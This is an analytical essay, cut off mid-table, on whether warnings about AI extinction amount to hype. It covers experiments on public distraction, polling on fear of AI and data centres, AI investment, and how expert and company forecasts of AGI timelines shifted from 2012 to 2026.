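Critics such as Ryan Calo argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

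| | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| Study 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| Study 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then responded to statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

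Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning that they recorded them publicly before collecting data so that they couldn't pick convenient ones afterwards. Even if all 69 were false, about three would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by luck, so the researchers also applied a stricter test that corrects for this. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings.

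| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | | +0.25, significant |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

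"Significant" here means that the result passed the stricter test. Six of the seven numbers for immediate harm are positive, and the only significant one is an increase. They should be negative if extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms. After reading about extinction, people also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The exception is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The drop narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). It did not appear in Study 3, which was larger, so it was probably chance. However, Study 3 had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect confined to Britain.

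The experiments have other limits. Five headlines are a small dose compared with years of news, and by 2024 many participants must already have heard that AI might kill everyone. The original question about capability also mixed up whether AI could cause a harm with whether it would, which is one reason Hoes and Gilardi ran the later studies.

The main limit of the experiments is that they measured what individuals worry about. People can add a new worry without dropping an old one, but legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential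 policy agendas have made documented harms less visible. So Calo's argument about the public looks wrong, but these experiments don't test his argument about institutions.

The same results help show whether making AI seem dangerous also makes it seem powerful. Frightening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. An investor would care whether it also seemed more capable of useful work. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate AI's benefits and have published their data, so anyone could check whether the extinction headlines raised those ratings too. They did not ask whether people would pay more for an AI product or invest in the company that made it.

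### From public fear to company money

Private investment in AI more than tripled between 2023 and 2025 without a rise in public fear. Over the same period, the share of people concerned about AI in Pew's surveys slipped from 52% to 50%, and the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31%. Professional investors weren't following rising public alarm, though they could still have been reacting to warnings about AI.

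Warnings plainly attract press attention. The companies do not seem to have enjoyed the result. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the AI labs as "in full panic" in September because they thought the public disliked AI and despised data centres, and said that this worry predated the latest warnings from inside Anthropic. In April OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and rule by a small elite, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. She predicted that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". Her job was to sell AI, and she evidently regarded fear as a weakness in a competitor's pitch. But Anthropic was then reporting a higher annualised revenue than OpenAI, $30 billion against $25 billion, so the weakness can't have been costing it much. (Dresser said that Anthropic's accounting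 inflated its figure by $8 billion.)

Fear could also increase demand for AI. Serazio argues that people will let AI into their lives only if they think it is good enough, and that talk of extinction helps persuade them that it is. Pew's surveys show little sign of this.

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
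| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Use of ChatGPT more than doubled while concern stayed the same. (Pew changed its question about use in 2026, so the last increase is less certain than the others.) The most common use is searching for information, reported by 42% of adults. That fits Axios' observation that most people see AI as little more than a cleverer Google search. The idea that AI might end civilisation probably draws few of them to use it.

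Worry may have slowed this growth. In February 2026 about half of American adults still did not use chatbots, and 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% trusted information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 80% would refuse a job with an AI program as their supervisor. These doubts concern privacy, accuracy and work rather than human survival. They do not necessarily keep people away, since young adults use chatbots more than older adults do and are now the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

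Anthropic, the company most associated with warnings about AI, depends very little on the public's mood. Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of adults used its chatbot, Claude, in February 2026, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from businesses, and household surveys don't measure what frightens or impresses corporate buyers.

### Votes and data centres

Public fear has produced strong support for rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Politico found that 48% favoured a pause.

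Fear of catastrophe may not be needed to win this support. Engagious tested six policies and found that people backed them whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want more public involvement in AI policy, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They conclude that stories about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more effectively than stories about extinction, which had not led to sustained political action. A company that wanted to frighten voters into demanding regulation would therefore do better to talk about unemployment than extinction.

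Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Brockman's spending makes little sense if OpenAI expects public fear to lead to rules that shut out its competitors. President Trump also resisted calls for a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, so fear of losing to a rival again helped AI companies more than fear of AI did.

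Opposition to data centres threatens the companies more directly, because they need data centres to grow. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, including 31% of adults who strongly opposed them.

It is less clear that fear of AI is behind the opposition to data centres. Among opponents in Quinnipiac's poll, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, all of which would apply to any large industrial building. But the poll listed only those three reasons, so nobody could have picked extinction. Talking Points Memo describes hostility to data centres and fear of extinction as two separate kinds of opposition to AI.

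Hostility to AI has also turned violent. Platformer reported that a criminal complaint accuses a 20-year-old man of firebombing Sam Altman's home in April 2026 and then threatening to kill the people in OpenAI's headquarters. Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer, whose columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, replied that AI executives had helped create the public's hostility by spending a decade describing the technology as imminent and dangerous.

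### Small shareholders

Before Anthropic's listing, the public could hardly have financed OpenAI or Anthropic out of fear. People could buy shares in Nvidia or Microsoft, but those purchases did not put money into the labs.

Now they can buy Anthropic's shares too, perhaps as insurance against losing their jobs to AI, though polls suggest this motive is weaker than it sounds. People would buy such insurance to protect their own wages, and in March only 30% of employed Americans were worried about their own jobs, although 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. The youngest generation was the most pessimistic about jobs, but it has had the least time to save. In a February survey by YouGov (2026), a majority of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI.

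## How expert forecasts of AGI have moved, 2012 to 2026

Whether companies are investing too much in AI depends partly on how soon AI will be able to do most human work. People who run AI companies have a financial reason to predict that this will happen soon. If their predictions are hype, people with nothing to sell should predict much later dates and have no reason to move their dates earlier when the companies do. Researchers have collected forecasts from such people for more than a decade, though they have seldom asked everyone the same question.

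### Surveys before ChatGPT

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked about 550 people when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The 170 who answered, 31% of those invited, gave a median of 2040. That was already a big change from 2006, when 41% of those who voted at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

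Enthusiasts strongly influenced the figure of 2040. Müller and Bostrom received 72 of their 170 answers from people who had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford that month, and this group's median was 2040. The 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors had a median of 2050. The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only those 29 were leading experts. In his own survey, AI experts gave 2061 and roboticists gave 2065. He also asked readers of an article about a poker-playing program, and they gave 2039, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). These readers knew the least about AI of the three groups and had nothing to gain from predicting an early date.

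The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace, the project's lead researcher, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. For the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The 352 who replied (21%) put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061.

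The difference in definitions could explain much of the apparent two-decade delay in experts' AGI forecasts over three years. A machine that could do every job except surgery and plumbing would count for Müller and Bostrom, but not for Grace, whose definition allowed no exceptions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, which gave a date of 2060 for machines that could do "every or almost every task". Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. There is therefore no sign that researchers were bringing their dates forward before ChatGPT.

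### The fall from 2060 to 2047

AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022 with 738 researchers, and the forecast date for HLMI was 2060. In October 2023 it invited everyone who had published at any of six leading venues the year before, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the date had moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, after shifting by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

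Each of these dates is the year in which the respondents' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%, not the median of their individual dates. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Grace and colleagues fit a curve through each person's points, then average the curves. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 20%, 40% and 90%, the average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, although two of the three think it will probably take longer.

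The obvious explanation for the fall is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 between the two surveys. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from four more publication venues in 2023, but that does not explain the fall, because researchers from the original two gave similar answers to everyone else. Chance is also an unlikely cause. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested the change among people who had answered one form of the question and found a probability of about one in ten thousand that so large a difference would arise by chance.

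Between the surveys, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more pessimistic about its effects. On a general question about the effects of HLMI, the average probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. On a direct question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, it barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. This counts against the argument that the 2023 open letter and the extinction statement, which also came out between the surveys, had alarmed them.

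Their forecasts for particular abilities changed less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, including folding laundry and writing a good history essay. Researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a task expected in eight years can't move thirteen years closer. The difference still suggests that ChatGPT changed researchers' general sense of how far AI could advance more than their view of any single task.

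### All tasks or all occupations

The wording of the question affected the answers far more than ChatGPT's release did. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The dates should be close, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
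|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. Before asking about all occupations, they had asked respondents about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had invited them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem more remote. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would replace workers, though they were asked to ignore that. The answers are hard to reconcile. In 2016 the typical forecast put machines that could do an AI researcher's job at least 80 years away, whichever region the respondents had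 studied in, but put machines that could do every task 45 years away.

A subtler change in wording also mattered. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance gave a date of 2040, 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied a date of 2057, 34 years away. The published figure of 2047 combines the two. AI Impacts also used both forms of the question in 2022, so the fall since then is real, but the 2047 date is much less reliable than it looks.

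The same survey contains both 2040 and 2116 as dates for AGI, so people can quote it to make AGI sound either near or distant. A company that quotes only the early date is at worst reporting selectively, because the researchers did give that date.

### Newer surveys of researchers

AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

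Sceptics more often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. According to the researcher Teun van der Weij, the question was about scaling up current approaches in general, and 67% of respondents were academics, while 19% worked for companies.

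The survey did not produce a date for AGI, and a respondent who doubted that larger versions of today's systems will be enough could still expect somebody to find the missing idea within five years. Respondents also chose which themes to answer questions about. *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports that only 36% answered those on hype, so a headline percentage may describe the views of people who cared about its theme rather than the views of all 475 respondents. Still, three-quarters is a large majority, and it shows that many researchers reject the idea, popular with investors, that more computing will be enough.

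The chapter on ethics and safety in the society's report (AAAI, 2025) mentions the suspicion that companies stress extreme outcomes for their own benefit, and questions whether a story about AI wiping people out helps those companies.

### Asking the same people again

Results may differ between two surveys because they questioned different people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem by surveying the same group for three years. The group includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the industry. It also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have proven records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

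Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as paying a person to do the same work. An AI that was better than nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer would not qualify if it fell short of this standard in film editing.

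The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and expected it in 2047 if it happened.

The date of 2050 therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. An expert who held exactly the median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

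0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance given arrival this century has to be 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. This date makes the experts look a good deal more cautious than the headline does, but it is approximate, because the calculation treats the medians of three separate answers as one person's opinion.

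The panel had not answered this AGI question before, but nine months earlier it had forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. If publicity were driving expectations, the public's average should have risen at least as much as the other two groups', but it barely changed.

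The public also expects slower progress than experts do. Asked when AI would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

### Forecasts that people revise in public

Metaculus lets anyone forecast when AGI will arrive and change their forecast at any time. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, traces the site's main AGI question, which has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts. 80,000 Hours is a charity that gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI's dangers. In 2020 the median forecast put AGI about 50 years away. By early 2025 the median was around 2031, and by February 2026 it had moved later, to 2033. The question defines AGI by four conditions, including some skill with robots, so an AI that could do every office job might not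 count. An AI that could not do most remote jobs might still meet all four. The forecasters also change over time, and people unusually interested in AI are probably overrepresented among them.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks changes in individual forecasts. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, looked for people who had published at least two dated forecasts for AI that could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. It acknowledges that some of the forecasts fit this definition only loosely. From 2023 to early 2025, most people moved their dates earlier. During 2025, most of those who changed their forecasts moved them later, including Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it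 earlier. FutureSearch attributes the early optimism to ChatGPT and its return in 2026 to Anthropic's progress, an explanation that is plausible but untested.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that wants AI development to slow down, explains its revisions in more detail. Its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. In December 2025 it introduced a new forecasting model and moved its predicted dates later, largely because it now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before AI could write all the code.

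The AI Futures Project's forecasts reversed direction in April 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of his colleague Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. The dates moved mainly because they now estimated that the length of task AI could complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

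By August the group wanted a method that relied less on METR's measurements. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer one based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. The gain from AI is then the uplift minus 1, and the simplest version of the method assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a steady rate:

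months to go = d × log₂((A − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift now, d is the doubling time in months, and A is the uplift at which AI no longer needs human programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 5 and 20, which give

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

or May 2028. The result depends heavily on whose figures go in. METR had run an experiment that put the uplift at 1.2 at most, though it thought the result was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 delays the date to May 2029. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and their surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Those figures bring the date forward to May 2027. The choice between an outside experiment and the opinions of employees at a company preparing to sell shares therefore changes the forecast by two years.

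Taking everything into account, Kokotajlo forecast November 2027, Brendan Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030, though Lifland still gave a 10% chance to a date after October 2070. These dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. Another of the group's methods extrapolates AI revenue, so money from customers can now shorten a forecast, just as a shorter forecast can bring in money.

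The largest revision came on 10 November. METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, had just estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also saw a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar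 work before 2028.

The November forecast was released in a hurry, and its authors warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods extended recent trends at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each used different data.

### The forecasts side by side

The table gives the year by which each group or person saw a 50% chance of AGI, except for company leaders, who usually give a range without a probability.

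| When | Who | What they were forecasting | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 experts (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2016 | The same survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| 2017 | AI experts and roboticists (Walsh) | Nearly the same as Grace's definition for tasks | 2061 and 2065 |
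| 2019 | Machine learning researchers (Zhang and colleagues) | Every or almost every task | 2060 |
| 2020 | Metaculus | Four conditions, including robotics | About 2070 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2022 | The same survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
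| 2023 | The same survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| January 2025 | Leaders of AI companies (80,000 Hours) | AGI, without a shared definition | 2027–2030 |
| Early 2025 | Metaculus | Four conditions, including robotics | About 2031 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Automated coder | Late 2029 and early 2032 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus | Four conditions, including robotics | 2033 |
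| April 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland (AI Futures Project) | Automated coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| April–May 2026 | Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters, same panel | The same | 2047 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland (Lifland and colleagues) | Automated coder | November 2027 and January 2030 |
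| November 2026 | AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The dates in the last column are not directly comparable because the definitions differ. The experts of 2026 gave a later date than those of 2012, but they were forecasting a much more demanding milestone. In surveys and forecasts that kept the same definition, the predicted dates have become much earlier since 2020, although they moved later in 2025.

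Müller and Bostrom noted that people tend to predict AI about 25 years ahead, whenever they are asked. Their own respondents put it 27 years away, and both the researchers surveyed in 2023 and the panel's experts in 2026 put it 24 years away. But the 2016 survey's forecast was 45 years and the Metaculus forecast is now 7, so the pattern is too unreliable to justify dismissing the forecasts.

### Whether people with a stake give earlier dates

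The Economist suspected that some of the grandest claims came "with at least one eye on marketing" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Company leaders do give earlier dates for AGI than most other people. 80,000 Hours lists the year by which each group saw a 25% chance of AGI.

| Group | When asked | 25% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 |
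| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 |

The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, so their date exaggerates the difference. Comparing company leaders with Metaculus is fairer because both dates are from the same month. Those dates are one year apart, although Metaculus's definition of AGI also requires skill with robots. Most Metaculus forecasters have no AI company to promote, so people can expect AGI soon without having a financial stake in it.

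These forecasters do share an interest in AI with the company leaders, and interest seems to predict early dates better than money does. In 2012, when hardly anyone was getting rich from AGI, people who had attended a conference on AGI gave a date ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did. Interest can also lead to a financial stake. Someone who thinks AGI is ten years away is more likely to start a company to build it than someone who thinks it is a century away, so company leaders would give early dates even if none of them exaggerated.

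The 2026 panel offers more support for the critics. Its experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 25%, even assuming it arrives this century. That year is about a decade later than the dates company leaders were giving. The panel's strict definition of AGI explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Grace and colleagues compared industry and academic researchers' views on how HLMI would turn out, but not on when it would arrive. Both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median chance of 5%, and industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about extremely good ones. The largest difference they found in expected dates was by where researchers had studied, which has no obvious connection with money. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America in 74. By 2023, people who had studied in Asia still gave earlier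 dates, by 11 years.

Individuals do not divide neatly by financial interest either. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists dates that well-known people gave in 2024 and 2025. Amodei said 2026 or 2027 and Elon Musk 2029. But Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google, said 2028 to 2030, while Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta, said 2040 to 2050 or later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* mentions Ege Erdil, who has argued in public that AGI is several decades away. He co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work and could presumably raise money more easily if AGI were close. Kokotajlo gives some of the earliest dates of all, and he uses them to argue for a pause that would cost AI companies dearly. (He is not a disinterested party, since a near date also makes his group's work seem more urgent to donors.)

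People with the same employer disagree too. In a review for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates. If a stake in the company decided the answer, they should agree more than that. (AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of the review, under the direction of human researchers who checked it.)

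Employees' private statements are better evidence of sincerity. The AI Futures Project reports that some researchers at AI companies expect automated AI research even sooner than it does, and say so both publicly and privately. They would have little reason to give a sales pitch in private to forecasters who have nothing to invest. However, the group chose which researchers to mention, and it notes that many others expect automated AI research to take longer.

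A predicted date for AGI is closer to hype when AGI isn't defined. The State of AI Report, a yearly review written by investors, puts AGI in 2027 without saying what would count. If AI can write most software but can't run a shop at the end of 2027, the investors and their critics could both claim to have been right. Company leaders often leave AGI undefined too, while Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute set conditions in advance.

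### Whether both groups moved together

Forecasters with and without a financial stake in AI have mostly moved their AGI dates in the same direction. Academics, hobby forecasters and company leaders all shortened their forecasts after ChatGPT. In 2025, Metaculus forecasters and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both moved their dates later. Anthropic raised $16.5 billion in two large rounds that year, so an executive who chose dates to impress investors would have had a strong reason to keep his unchanged.

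As a group, company leaders seem to have changed their forecasts less than outsiders have. In January 2025 they expected AGI in two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, found that leaders of the top labs and some other forecasters expected it in one to four years, which gives the same dates. The ranges are rough, but they do not show leaders pushing the date back each year to keep AGI conveniently close.

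Company and outside forecasts would move together if everyone were responding to the same progress in AI, but also if outsiders were copying the companies. These explanations are hard to separate because outsiders depend on the companies for evidence. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast in November because of an assessment that METR could make only with Anthropic's internal data, and some of the project's other estimates use surveys of Anthropic's staff. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but this is difficult when only the companies can see their newest models.

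However, copying company leaders does not explain the 2025 changes in outsiders' forecasts very well. Outsiders moved their dates later that year, while company leaders as a group did not. The reasons forecasters published in 2026 were about what models could do, not what executives had predicted.

### Whether money follows the forecasts

Investment since 2022 doesn't fit the claim that investors buy AI companies because they expect AGI soon. If they did, they should invest more when forecasts shorten and less when they lengthen. Private investment in AI fell slightly in 2023, the year researchers moved their forecast for HLMI thirteen years earlier, although generative AI received much more than the year before. Private investment more than doubled in 2025, while most published forecasts moved later. Forecasts shortened again in early 2026, yet investors paid less for each dollar of Anthropic's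 sales in May than in February.

The forecasts changed direction only three times, and investors may have their own dates in mind that no survey records. A forecast shift from 2031 to 2033 would also matter little to a fund that already expected AGI within ten years. But investors who followed these forecasts closely should have become at least a little more cautious in 2025.

Nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Lifland and colleagues published their forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027. They meant it as a reason to pause, but a shareholder could have taken it to mean that Anthropic would soon be able to replace its highest-paid staff with software.

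## Forecasts scored against what AI has done

Anyone can check a dated forecast for hype once the date arrives. The first AI researchers' forecasts were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the earliest AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to have substantially solved the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation".

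Governments paid for much of this work and eventually lost patience. In 1966 a committee advising the American government found that computer translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding for it soon ended. Britain ended its support for AI research at most universities after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. DARPA cut its AI spending at about the same time. This history is a good reason to distrust predicted dates for AGI.

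### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, invited people to forecast where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the 421 participants' answers. A critic would expect these people to exaggerate, because half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

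| Subject | Level when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
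| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated how well AI would do at repairing software and underestimated how well it would do at cybersecurity and computer use. Their mathematics forecasts were very accurate, though some of them had help because a new OpenAI model scored 24% while people were still answering.

Respondents' largest error was in forecasting revenue. The starting figure they saw was out of date, and the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

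Epoch AI says the cybersecurity forecast was too low partly because many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, since evidence of hacking ability would bring scrutiny. These respondents assumed that looking dangerous was bad for business, which is the opposite of what critics of the warnings believe.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median chances were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect:

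(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26.

Answering 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. These forecasters were alarmed about AI, but they did slightly worse than that because they weren't alarmed enough. There were only three questions, though, and OpenAI sets its own ratings, so a sceptic could call the increases further advertising.

Accuracy over one year is also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

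### Eighteen months of underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with what AI had done by October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, though only slightly.

| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | What happened |
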